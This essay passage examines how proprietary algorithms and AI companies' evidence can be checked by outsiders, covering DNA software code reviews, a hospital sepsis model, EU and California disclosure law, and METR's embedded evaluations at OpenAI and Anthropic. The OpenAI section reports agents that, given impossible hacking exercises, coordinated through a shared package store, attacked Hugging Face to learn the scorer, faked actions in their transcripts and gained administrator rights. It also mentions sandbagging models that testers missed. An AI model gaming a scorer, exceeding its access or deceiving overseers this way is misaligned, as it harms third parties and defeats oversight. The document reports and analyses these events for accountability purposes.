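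The laboratory said the change hadn't affected FST's method and dismissed Adams's criticisms as cosmetic. It continued to defend the program, which it had already replaced at the beginning of 2017, months before the code became public. New Jersey judges later wrote that the review had shown FST to be unreliable and that it "had to be eliminated". The measurements don't support a conclusion that strong. If casework resembled the test mixtures, the label would have changed in a few dozen of the 1,350 cases, a small share, though the change could matter a great deal to those defendants.

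Judge Caproni's first order was a protective order, which lets named people see secret material on condition that they don't pass it on. It protected the laboratory's code, but it also barred Adams from discussing his findings, so other people convicted with FST couldn't fully use them. Caproni lifted the order in October 2017 at ProPublica's request. The laboratory then faced calls to review old cases, but the program had little commercial value left to lose, because the laboratory had retired it and no other laboratory had adopted it.

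### Errors that code reviewers missed

A fault in STRmix, a program that competes with FST, was discovered through casework rather than code review. Lawyers nevertheless often cite STRmix alongside FST as proof that code review finds errors. In December 2014 a laboratory in Queensland, Australia, noticed a problem in a case and told the developers, who corrected the fault within a week. It could appear only in mixtures that analysts had attributed to three or four people, and only under several further conditions.

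STRmix (2016) reports that checks of about 17,000 calculations in South Australia found 15 in which correcting the fault helped the defendant. The likelihood ratio fell from about 13 million to 500,000 in one of them, which is still very strong evidence, and from 2 to 1 in another, which is no evidence. Queensland issued new statements in 24 cases. The developers say they know of no retrials or false matches in Australia or New Zealand caused by the fault.

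By early 2021, STRmix's developers knew of 14 faults in released versions. According to STRmix (2021), users or developers noticed three because of odd results and found the other 11 by separately recalculating parts of the program's work. Outsiders had inspected the code three times without finding a fault that affected performance, although some were present. The developers compiled the list themselves and have an obvious interest in playing down code review. But the admission is also awkward for them, because it means that customers can't take much comfort from those three inspections.

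The program's results could be recalculated separately because its developers publish their formulas and it reports many intermediate results. That is also disclosure, even without the code. FST's users couldn't have recalculated its results correctly from the published method, which left out the function that dropped loci.

An update to a program can also undo an earlier correction. STRmix's *Summary of miscodes*, last updated in May 2024, lists 15 faults, including one that occurred when the program counted past 2,147,483,647, the largest number it could store. This fault could produce a ratio that wrongly excluded a real contributor. The developers had fixed it in one series of versions but accidentally brought it back while making the code more efficient. A code review or test of an earlier version would not have protected someone whose case used the later one.

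Adams had also read STRmix's code, and a court in Washington State wrote that he had found issues that "negatively affected" how it worked. The developers reply that he testified only that he had learned important things from the code that he couldn't have learned elsewhere. A protective order kept him from revealing what he had learned, so outsiders can't tell whether the court described his findings fairly.

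### Eight and a half years of reading

In April 2017 two men fired into a crowd in Jersey City, killing one person and wounding a ten-year-old girl. Police arrested Corey Pickett and Jonathan Ferrara nearby. Some of the DNA from a revolver and a ski mask was unsuitable for ordinary analysis, so prosecutors sent the data to a company called Cybergenetics. Its program, TrueAllele, linked Pickett to both items and did not link Ferrara to any of the samples. Pickett's lawyers asked for the code before they questioned Mark Perlin, the company's co-founder, about the program's reliability.

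Perlin estimated that the code had 170,000 lines and that a person reading ten lines an hour would need eight and a half years to finish. Cybergenetics nevertheless offered to let a defence expert inspect it. The two sides argued for months over the terms, which appear in the New Jersey Appellate Division's *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021).

| | Cybergenetics' first offer | Defence's proposal |
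|---|---|---|
| Notes | By hand, and given to the company afterwards | Notes, screenshots and extracts for the expert's report |
| Tools | A computer for viewing the code, under supervision and on video | A separate computer with the software the expert needs |
| Penalty for a breach | An automatic $1,000,000 | Civil and criminal penalties for a wilful breach |
| Competitors | Barred | Barred |

The company later let the expert keep the notes, but it insisted that they be handwritten and that the automatic penalty apply. The defence would also have needed $3,000,000 of insurance for the penalty. Adams, again the defence's expert, said he needed to run the code and doubted that any expert would accept the liability.

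The trial judge refused the defence's request, but the appeal judges reversed that decision in February 2021. If such a program is new to New Jersey's courts, a defendant who shows a particular need may now see its code and its records of tests, faults and changes. To decide whether there is a need, a judge must consider whether the request has a rational basis, how specific it is, how the court can protect the owner, and anything else unusual about the case. The appeal judges found no other order with terms as rigid as the company's. They pointed to a model order for patent cases in northern California, which has no automatic penalty even though the secrets may be worth far more. They also used Perlin's estimate against the company, because it suggested that merely looking at the code would be useless.

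Prosecutors reasonably argued that nobody needed the code. TrueAllele had been through 36 validation studies, and the relevant national guidelines call for testing but not code review. Eighteen courts had refused requests for independent review. The New Jersey Appellate Division replied that Perlin had written six of the seven studies in peer-reviewed journals and advised on the seventh, and that none of the studies checked whether the code carried out the method correctly. One group also pointed out that the version used in Pickett's case was newer than all the studies the prosecution had cited.

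The appeal judges overstated part of their case. Early in their opinion, they wrote that analysts found STRmix's errors after its developers had to reveal the code, but much later they conceded that testing had revealed the errors first. FST supports their decision better, as does a breathalyser in which reviewers found errors after New Jersey's Supreme Court opened up its code. The judges accepted that faults in other programs don't prove that TrueAllele has any, and their decision to give the defence a way to look for faults isn't evidence of them either.

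The case does show that the owner's interests can often be protected. Cybergenetics had offered to show its code, so it must have thought some form of inspection was safe, and the state's lawyers conceded that disclosure wouldn't harm the prosecution. Other judges have disagreed about whether to require disclosure. *Innovating Criminal Justice* (Ram, 2018) describes a Californian case in which Perlin refused to show the code even under a protective order and the judge refused to compel him. In a federal case, *United States v. Ellis*, the court required disclosure of TrueAllele's code under an order that also covered other material (Graham, Attaran and Matthews, 2022, *Litigating DNA Software Panel*).

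### A hospital program and its missed patients

Outsiders can sometimes check a proprietary product thoroughly without seeing its code. Epic, which sells patient-record software, offers hospitals a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of American hospitals were using the model before *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) compared its predictions with what happened during 38,455 hospital stays.

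Patients developed sepsis in 7% of those stays. The model's AUROC was 0.63, where guessing would give 0.5 and Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that the model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis and still gave frequent false alarms, and that Epic disputed the study.

Epic identified sepsis cases by the codes that hospitals use for billing, while the researchers used a clinical definition and thought billing codes were too imprecise to help hospitals or patients. One of the researchers, quoted in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, said that Epic's own analysis wasn't wrong. Epic's figures may therefore have been accurate, but for a less useful definition of sepsis. A hospital could have learned this before buying the model by asking how Epic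 defined sepsis and when it counted a prediction as correct. Epic could have answered both questions without revealing the model's weights to competitors.

A later study covered nine hospitals and more than 800,000 patient visits between January 2020 and June 2022. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more people with several illnesses, which presumably have a particular need for warnings. So neither Epic's figure nor the 0.63 is a safe guide to how the model will do elsewhere. The study doesn't cover versions released after the study period.

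The researchers needed only the model's predictions and a record of which patients developed sepsis, and a university hospital that used the model had both. DNA analysts have no later outcome to check a result against, so they have more reason to ask for the code or for a method whose results they can recalculate.

### What the person refused is entitled to know

None of this helps someone who wants to know why an automated system rejected them. In Austria, a mobile phone company refused a customer a contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The customer asked how the assessment worked, and the dispute reached the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, as *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (2025).

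EU data protection law entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that the company must explain, concisely and in terms the person can understand, the procedure and principles it actually applied to their data. The explanation must let the person "understand and challenge the automated decision", according to the court's press release on the ruling, *Automated credit assessment* (2025). A complicated formula isn't enough, because most people couldn't work out from it what had counted against them. Explaining how different information about the person would have changed the result may be enough.

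If the lender sent a refused applicant its eleven numbers, a tester would learn everything about the model, but the applicant might not learn anything from them. The lender would help the applicant with a sum of 2.0 more by writing that the same application from an ordinary district would have succeeded. That letter reveals only one comparison, which is far too little to copy the model.

A company that believes an explanation would expose a trade secret must give the disputed information to a court or data protection authority, which weighs the company's interests against those of the person seeking the explanation in each case. A country cannot set a blanket rule that trade secrets take priority. The law firm briefing *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* (Arthur Cox, 2025) treats this disclosure as a practical step that companies now have to plan for.

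This arrangement also partly addresses the bouncer problem. The applicant still can't tell whether the stated reason is true, but an official who has both the letter and the model can compare them. The comparison takes technical skill that a court may not have. Stibbe's *CJEU confirms "right of explanation"* notes that the Austrian court had appointed an expert, while the judges in the Loomis case had to question two lawyers who didn't know how COMPAS worked.

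### Which disputes reach a court

The programs that outside experts have read may have more faults than others, because they weren't chosen at random. Defence lawyers ask for code when a program's result matters to a case and they can find an expert to read it, which many defendants can't afford. Judges are also more likely to grant a request if the expert can already point to a likely problem. One therefore can't use the number of faults found in FST or STRmix to estimate the number in programs that no outsider has seen.

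The courts' refusals are not evidence that the programs work. Loomis lost without anyone in the case examining whether COMPAS weighed its factors properly. The 18 refusals over TrueAllele were not 18 independent judgments, because the first court relied on two studies that Perlin had helped to write, and several later courts relied on the first court's decision. The New Jersey Appellate Division called the result an authority "house of cards".

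The cases are also a poor guide to how much an owner loses by disclosing code. The New York laboratory had already retired FST when its code became public. STRmix's developers offer their code to defence experts under a confidentiality agreement and kept doing so after three inspections, which suggests that competitors hadn't gained much from those inspections. Neither example shows how much a company would lose if an expert leaked the code of a successful product. A company that feared such a loss might try to settle or keep its product out of the case, leaving no judgment to study.

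## Reports from evaluations inside frontier AI companies

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each invited METR, a non-profit tester, to work inside the company, an arrangement known as embedded evaluation. No court had ordered them to do so. Both companies kept a redaction right, which let them remove non-public information from whatever METR published. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), published in August, covers a cyberattack by OpenAI's agents. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published in November, covers how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research.

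| | OpenAI, August 2026 | Anthropic, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Time and staff | Three people for six days | The equivalent of two and a half full-time people for eleven weeks |
| What they saw | About 1,300 agent transcripts, 1.2 million message-board entries | Internal test scores, computing used in training, staff numbers, use of AI |
| Staff they spoke to | Nine researchers | About 15 interviews |
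| What the company could remove | Anything non-public, except the general scope and terms of the work | Anything non-public, except whether it had removed something and whether the findings depended on it |
| What it did remove | Most verbatim reasoning, some details of the main model | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |
| Payment | None, but free use of OpenAI's models | None, but free use of Anthropic's models |

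### An attack by OpenAI's own agents

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises. Each agent had to break into a target program through one specified weakness. ExploitGym's makers estimate that 30 to 40% of the targets can't be broken into that way, and agents with impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 found they could leave messages in a shared store of software packages. Around 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, apparently to find clues to how the exercises' automatic scorer worked.

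Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research investigated at OpenAI's offices. They and the company agreed on seven questions, mostly about what the agents had done, how they had reasoned and whether they had worked together or hidden anything. OpenAI added one about whether the exercises had contributed to the bad behaviour, which was fair given the impossible tasks, though the answer could also shift some of the blame from the model to the test.

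The agreement did not cover whether the attack was part of a wider pattern, how training had produced the behaviour, or whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate. OpenAI had already said publicly that agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May, and that they kept breaking into its own systems after 13 July, the last day the investigators were to consider. Readers therefore got a detailed independent account of about a week, but not of the months before or the days after.

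METR thinks a thorough investigation needs more access than it had at OpenAI. According to The Decoder, it wants investigators to be able to run every model involved, reproduce the behaviour in similar situations, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for earlier incidents. At OpenAI, its investigators could interview staff and read nearly complete transcripts. They couldn't query the main unreleased model, which accounted for about 95% of the attackers, because OpenAI had encrypted it and closed it even to its own researchers. That was a sensible precaution after an attack, but it kept the investigators from testing what the model would do in other circumstances.

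### Checking evidence that the company selected

An embedded tester usually works with the data the company provides. On the first visit, OpenAI gave the investigators about 285 transcripts, chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. A sample chosen that way will include many attackers but may miss agents that read the message board and did something else. In their drafts, the investigators pointed out such gaps, and OpenAI invited them back twice. By the third visit, it had given them 1,196 transcripts, selected by a simple search for the message board's address. The investigation grew from two days to six, and METR says it expanded and revised its account considerably as a result.

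The investigators then tested whether the new set was complete by drawing 100 messages at random from the board and looking for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. They estimated that the agents in their set had written well over 95% of the messages. If missing agents had written a tenth of the messages, about ten of the 100 should have had no matching transcript, which would have been hard to miss. To defeat this check, a company would have to alter the messages and the transcripts consistently, which is much harder than leaving out some files.

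The agents had also tampered with their own records, another possible source of false evidence. At least 96 transcripts contained faked actions, where the record showed one command but the agent had run another. The examples METR found were small, obvious tests, and the agents' reasoning suggests they wanted to fool the automatic scorer, not people. But METR can't rule out subtler cases. By 19 July agents had also gained administrator rights on machines that ran the package store, and OpenAI copied the message board a day later. METR thinks it unlikely that the agents had altered the messages, and found no successful deletion in the transcripts it read.

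The investigation's analysis is weaker than its data. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators had AI agents read them, using about $400,000 worth of free credits. These agents ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model as the other 5% or so of the attackers. The agents left a large amount of data out of an early chart and invented differences between two sets of transcripts. When one attacker used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless description, the agent summarising this didn't make clear that the submission was deceptive.

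METR didn't catch Sol lying, but isn't confident that it would have noticed. Using another developer's model would have been less awkward, but OpenAI would have had to let its confidential transcripts pass through a rival's computers. Three people could not have covered this material in six days without AI help.

### What OpenAI removed

The investigators' private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning. OpenAI limited the public version to 30 of them, citing intellectual property, and METR paraphrased others. OpenAI also removed figures for the length of the transcripts, part of one agent's name, and some context about how it had trained and used the main model. METR says nothing important to its conclusions is missing apart from the redactions marked in the text.

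Another 70 short passages would have been of little use for distillation, since the copying campaigns Anthropic described involved millions of exchanges. A passage could still reveal something about how OpenAI trains its models, which may be a better reason for the limit. But the limit has a drawback for readers, who can't judge from a paraphrase whether METR understood the original. This matters because the agents' reasoning was clipped and full of private terms, and METR marks places where it wasn't sure what a passage meant.

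OpenAI published its own account on the same day. It is 37 pages long, and METR and Redwood's is 91 (Fortune, 2026). The two do not independently confirm each other, since both rely on OpenAI's records and OpenAI drew on METR's work. METR hadn't seen OpenAI's account before publication and didn't check its claims. Hugging Face's records are a better test. Hugging Face reports that it cut off the agents' access on 13 July, and the transcripts match that date. Outsiders can compare accounts on such points, but they cannot check what METR says about the agents' motives.

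### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times. It guesses that AI caused most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%. If the rate has doubled and the causes add up, everything else Anthropic did would alone have raised the rate to about 1.2 times the old one.

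The main public evidence is an index that combines many benchmark results into one score. On Anthropic's version of the index, scores since October 2025 have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give values from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other developers' models, it got 1.4. METR suggests this number is lower either because Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low or because Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

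Some of this evidence could only have come from inside the companies. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who looked only at released models could argue that progress had jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and had otherwise kept its old pace. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) The scores of unreleased models, which Anthropic let METR publish, make that argument hard to defend because they raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. Outsiders can test the released models themselves, but they have to accept the scores of the unreleased ones as given.

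Most of the other evidence is missing. METR had seen measurements from several stages of training, the amount of computing used for each, and forecasts for a future model. It could state its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the supporting evidence that METR considered most informative. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, but says some redactions are hard even to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect.

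Mowshowitz notes that the analysis of possible bottlenecks was among the redactions. METR found no bottleneck that would stop progress from speeding up further, and that finding matters more for the future than the exact rate of progress today. A reader who suspects that Anthropic will run short of computing power, for example, can't see whether METR considered that possibility or, if it did, why it wasn't persuaded.

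Redactions on this scale are unusual for METR. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, on the danger of AI agents escaping control inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR said that no company had removed anything important to its conclusions beyond what it noted in the text. METR puts a statement like this at the top of each report, so readers can tell a lightly edited report from one that has lost most of its evidence. A tester who isn't allowed to disclose redactions can't give readers that warning.

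The difference between the cases fits Coe and Vaynman's argument that inspection is hardest when what the inspector has to see is close to what must stay secret. At OpenAI, METR was studying what agents had done in a failed test, most of which could be described without explaining how to build the model. At Anthropic, the evidence that research had sped up was the research itself. Another developer would want to know how much computing Anthropic uses for each stage of training and what it gets in return.

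### One risk report with two wordings

Before the November assessment, Anthropic had estimated in its August risk report how much AI was speeding up its research. METR also read the private version of this report, and *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two versions. In the public one, Anthropic wrote that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor ...". In the private one, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one of the leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97.

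The public wording was consistent with the private estimate but still misleading, because someone who reads "not yet by a factor of 2" could easily imagine a factor of 1.3 or 1.5. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

The number two matters because Anthropic's safety policy treats it as a threshold. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), Anthropic reaches the threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. The acceleration must also plausibly come from AI and not just from more computing power or other inputs. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models in mid-July was low, but thought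 it plausible that the models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

This redaction is harder to justify than those in November. A rival learns almost nothing useful from knowing that the speed-up is close to two. Anthropic must have accepted this by November, when it let METR publish an estimate of about two and the range around it. The private report may have contained measurements that deserved protection, but Anthropic could have withheld those and still said how close it was to its own limit.

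Cotra works for METR and took part in the OpenAI investigation, but had no part in the Anthropic assessment and hadn't seen the unredacted version. Cotra concluded from the public version alone that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. At the time, Anthropic was telling investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November the company said in an amended filing that it had met it. The company based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. The public evidence was therefore enough for an informed reader to challenge the company's position, but didn't show whether Anthropic had observed such a speed-up or only expected one.

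### The reasons for withholding, and a committee's request

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives two general reasons for keeping safety information private: some of it could help malicious actors, and some, such as details of computing and training, is commercially sensitive. Anthropic's solution is to show the information to evaluators and have them publish evidence and reasoned conclusions. Anthropic gave a narrower reason for the November redactions, saying they were meant to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers.

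That reason could reflect self-interest or caution. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry in September to slow its most advanced work. If faster progress is dangerous, so is helping rivals go faster. But a company that wanted only to protect its lead would redact the same pages and give the same reason, so an outsider cannot tell which motive mattered more.

In November, Liam Byrne, who chairs a committee of the British House of Commons, asked Anthropic for the full report. White (2026), who heads Anthropic's business in the UK and Ireland, refused in a letter of 4 December because the material was too sensitive. White said that Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions, accepted that the redactions made METR's work hard for others to verify, and was continuing to assess this trade-off.

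Byrne (2026) replied the same day and asked for a copy in confidence by 11 December. Byrne argued that commercial sensitivity might be a reason not to publish the material, but it doesn't rule out showing it confidentially to a parliamentary committee. Byrne also wrote that Anthropic's reasoning added to concerns that AI companies were putting competition ahead of public safety.

Byrne is right that the two requests are different. The committee doesn't build AI models, so a reason for withholding material from rivals applies to the committee only if it is likely to leak the material. Anthropic could reasonably worry about that, since politicians and their staff have less practice than METR in guarding technical secrets, and a leak can't be undone. But Anthropic would then need to argue that the committee can't keep a secret, and White doesn't argue that in the letter. Anthropic could also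 reduce the risk, for example by letting a few members and a technical adviser read the report in a closed room.

Mowshowitz would have liked fewer redactions but accepts them as necessary to get any report at all. He suggests that the US Congress use its power to demand the full version. A company that knows Congress may see its evidence might be less willing to invite METR next time. But if legislators never ask, the company alone decides which outsiders can see the evidence.

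### Whether the testers are independent

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR is too close to Anthropic, has too few staff, and has no authority that Anthropic can't take away. The essay appeared in September, after Amodei had promised embedded evaluators "employee-like access" and compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks.

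The first objection rests partly on METR's acknowledgement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties to a client would have to withdraw from the audit.

METR's criticism of the August wording is some evidence against the charge that it is too friendly, and so is a review it published in May. METR (2026) examined the part of Anthropic's February risk report on AI-driven research and found that it didn't adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied on a survey of how people used a model, and METR criticised the survey's small sample, vague questions and framing. METR also thought the argument overlooked the possibility that research could speed up a great deal before AI had fully automated it.

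Pressure on testers can also be indirect. In a footnote to the OpenAI report, METR says its work depends on good relationships with companies. During the investigation, its staff were aware that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders after serious incidents. METR stands by its conclusions but says these considerations affected its decisions about drafting, editing and redaction. It deserves credit for admitting this, but the tone is probably somewhat milder than a tester that didn't depend on those relationships would have chosen, and METR probably accepted some redactions it might otherwise have opposed.

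Gyges's point about authority is the strongest of the three, because METR depends on the companies' consent however much integrity it has. Anthropic can end METR's access, whereas a bank can't turn away its supervisors. OpenAI chose the dates and agreed the questions before anyone entered the building.

The arrangement at Anthropic has grown since Gyges wrote. In October, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that six METR employees had equipment and desks in Anthropic's offices, though Anthropic could still require them to redact certain sensitive findings. Anthropic also works with SecureBio and Accenture, and was in early talks with Hugging Face. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of policy, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. Nobody without the redacted data can repeat most of the November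 assessment. Having several evaluators would help if they examine the same questions, but if each gets a different subject, the public will still depend on one organisation's word for each conclusion.

### A broader measure of openness

Embedded evaluations examine a few questions in depth at a few companies. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, from Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models, instead scores developers on what they publish about a long list of subjects. The *Anthropic Transparency Report* in the index's December 2025 edition gave Anthropic the point for disclosing how it acquires training data. It cited a passage saying that the company had used public web pages, non-public data from third parties, work by paid contractors, data from users who had consented, and data it had generated itself.

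The passage deserves a higher score than publishing nothing would. But it doesn't give the amount of each kind of data or name the third parties, and a tester couldn't use it to find out whether the training data included a benchmark's questions. The index is useful for comparing how much companies disclose about themselves and for noticing when they start disclosing less, but a company could improve its score considerably without making any of its safety claims easier to check.

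### What a conclusion is worth without its evidence

A reader who can't see the evidence has to treat the tester as an instrument and ask how often it gives the right reading. The report then counts in the same way as DNA evidence in court, through a likelihood ratio:

odds after the report = odds before × likelihood ratio

Suppose an auditor announces that the lender's model is biased but has to withhold the data. The auditor reports bias in 80% of biased models and 20% of fair ones, so this report is four times as likely if the model is biased as if it is fair. A reader who thought bias was as likely as not should now put its probability at 80%. The conclusion is therefore informative even without the evidence, but the reader can't get beyond 80% by thinking harder about the report. With the data, the reader could check whether the auditor was wrong in this case.

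Nobody has a figure like 80% for how reliable METR's judgments about research speed are, so readers have to estimate this from work they can examine, such as the reviews of Anthropic's risk reports and the checks on OpenAI's transcripts. This favours publishing as much as possible where secrets aren't at stake, because open reports give readers a reason to believe the closed ones.

Withholding evidence does the most harm when the evidence is ambiguous. If METR had found a memo stating that research was going twice as fast, another reader would have added little. But METR says that much of what Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations are very unsure how to combine the evidence. Brinsa attributes the estimate of a roughly twofold speedup to "most" of the METR staff who worked on it, so they may not have been unanimous. Outside specialists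 might have weighed the same measurements differently if they had been able to see them.

Anthropic's agreement with the findings adds some weight to them, since it has seen everything METR saw. People usually find a company most believable when it admits something that hurts it. This finding is worrying for safety, but Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, and investors may have been pleased to hear that its models were improving twice as fast. The admission is therefore weaker evidence than if it could only have hurt the company.

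Together, the published evidence and METR's judgment make it likely that Anthropic's progress has sped up. The size of the increase is much less certain, because the published analyses give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 and readers can't tell how far the unpublished evidence narrows that range. Anthropic could reduce this doubt without publishing anything more by letting a second group, with no ties to METR, read the same evidence and report whether it reaches the same number.

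## Laws and official guidance on what must be disclosed, and to whom

Anthropic decided which parts of METR's report the public could read, and whether a British parliamentary committee could read the rest. Laws take some of these decisions away from developers. Most of these laws let a public authority demand certain information, while the public gets a summary. Independent testers usually have no right of access unless an authority hires them.

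### Source code under the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, has strict rules for "high-risk" systems, including those that judge whether people are creditworthy. If our lender were in the EU and its eleven numbers were complicated enough to count as AI, it would have to keep technical documentation that explains the model's general logic and the relevance of its different parameters. The lender would check its own compliance, but the national financial regulator could demand the documentation and full access to the data used to train and test the model.

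Source code is harder to get. Under Article 74, an authority must give reasons for its request, and it can have the code only if it needs it to judge whether the system meets the Act's requirements. It must also have exhausted the checks it can make with the documentation and data, or found them insufficient.

This order works well for questions that testers can answer from outputs, such as how much approval rates differ between two groups, but less well for faults that nobody suspects. An expert discovered the New York crime laboratory's function for dropping DNA evidence by reading the code. A regulator whose tests had found nothing wrong with such a program would have struggled to show that the tests were insufficient.

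Source code may also be the wrong thing to ask for, because the code that runs a neural network is often short and generic, while the weights determine what the network does. Some AI systems, including many built into medical devices, need an outside check before sale. The Act lets the organisations that carry out these checks, called notified bodies, demand the trained model and its relevant parameters, though again only after other reasonable methods have failed.

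None of this applies yet. The rules for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force six days earlier and delayed them. The new date for stand-alone systems such as credit scores is 2 December 2027, as White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains. For systems embedded in products, it is 2 August 2028, according to Leaseurope, a trade association for leasing companies. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* notes that the delay covers the first three sections of the Act's third chapter, which contain the requirements for high-risk systems. Article 74 is in another chapter, but an authority can use it to request code only to check compliance with those requirements, so the power has no practical use until the requirements apply.

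The amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), attributes the delay partly to technical standards that weren't ready. It also makes it easier to check whether the flagged district stands in for ethnicity. That check can require data on applicants' ethnicity, which EU law specially protects. The original Act let makers of high-risk systems process such data to detect and correct bias, under strict safeguards. The amendment extends this permission to organisations that use those systems and to makers and users of other AI systems, but independent testers still have no right to the data.

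### The power to evaluate general-purpose models

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots. Developers' duties began on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission's power to enforce them began a year later. The Omnibus did not postpone either date.

The Commission starts by asking the developer for documents. If these don't show whether the developer is complying, or if the Commission wants to investigate a risk serious enough to affect the whole EU, its AI Office can evaluate the model under Article 92. It can demand access through an automated connection or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The text doesn't mention weights, but this wording seems broad enough to cover examining them on the developer's own machines. The Commission can also appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation.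 A developer that refuses access can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Unlike METR at OpenAI, the AI Office can therefore choose its own questions and continue an evaluation even if the developer withdraws consent. It is less certain that the AI Office can use its access well, since the British testers who missed the sandbagging models had the weights and plenty of time. The European Union says in the Omnibus that the Commission should give the AI Office enough permanent staff with the right expertise, but this is in the law's introductory part, which isn't legally binding.

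The Omnibus also gives the AI Office sole responsibility for most AI systems built on a general-purpose model when the same company or corporate group developed both. For these systems, the AI Office can request information and inspect premises. The law limits both powers, and the AI Office may not use a more general power to avoid those limits.

The public gets much less information about a general-purpose model. Developers must publish a summary of the content they used for training, and the Commission's template includes a list of the most heavily used web domains. A tester could learn from this list that a developer had copied a site that hosts benchmark questions, but not whether the developer had then filtered out the questions. Developers have until August 2027 to comply for models already on the market in August 2025.

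### What authorities must keep to themselves

Article 78 of the EU AI Act requires the Commission, national authorities, notified bodies and anyone else who helps apply the Act to keep what they learn confidential, including trade secrets and source code. Authorities may request only data that is strictly necessary, must protect it against cyberattacks, and must delete it when they no longer need it. Exceptions taken from EU trade secret law apply, for instance, to someone who reveals wrongdoing in the public interest.

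The Omnibus adds a restriction for very large online platforms and search engines, which also have to follow the EU's Digital Services Act. An authority that obtains information under one of the two laws can use it to enforce the other only with the company's agreement. That should reassure companies, but an official who finds evidence of a breach may be unable to use it.

These duties address the objection that a regulator might leak confidential material, as far as a law can. They don't help people who want to know why a regulator cleared a product. The regulator may have excellent reasons that rest entirely on confidential material, and the public then has to trust the regulator much as it has to trust METR. A person refused a loan can separately seek an explanation under data protection law, as the Austrian credit case showed.

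### California's rule for redactions

SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its strictest requirements apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators took part, though the law doesn't require them to use outside evaluators.

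Developers can redact these documents where necessary to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must then describe "the character and justification of the redaction" in the published version, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

METR's agreement with Anthropic let METR tell readers whether the findings depended on the missing information, which is more useful than the explanation SB 53 requires. The developer writes that explanation, and a phrase such as "computing details, removed as trade secrets" could refer to a trivial number or the main evidence. The five-year rule at least preserves the text for a later investigation, but the law gives no outside tester a right to read it.

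Large developers must also send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. Without these summaries, outsiders might learn nothing about a model before its release. Developers must normally report serious safety incidents within 15 days. Both the summaries and the incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law, so the state receives information that the public doesn't. Unlike the AI Office, the state has no power to test the models. Developers can be fined up to $1 million per violation.

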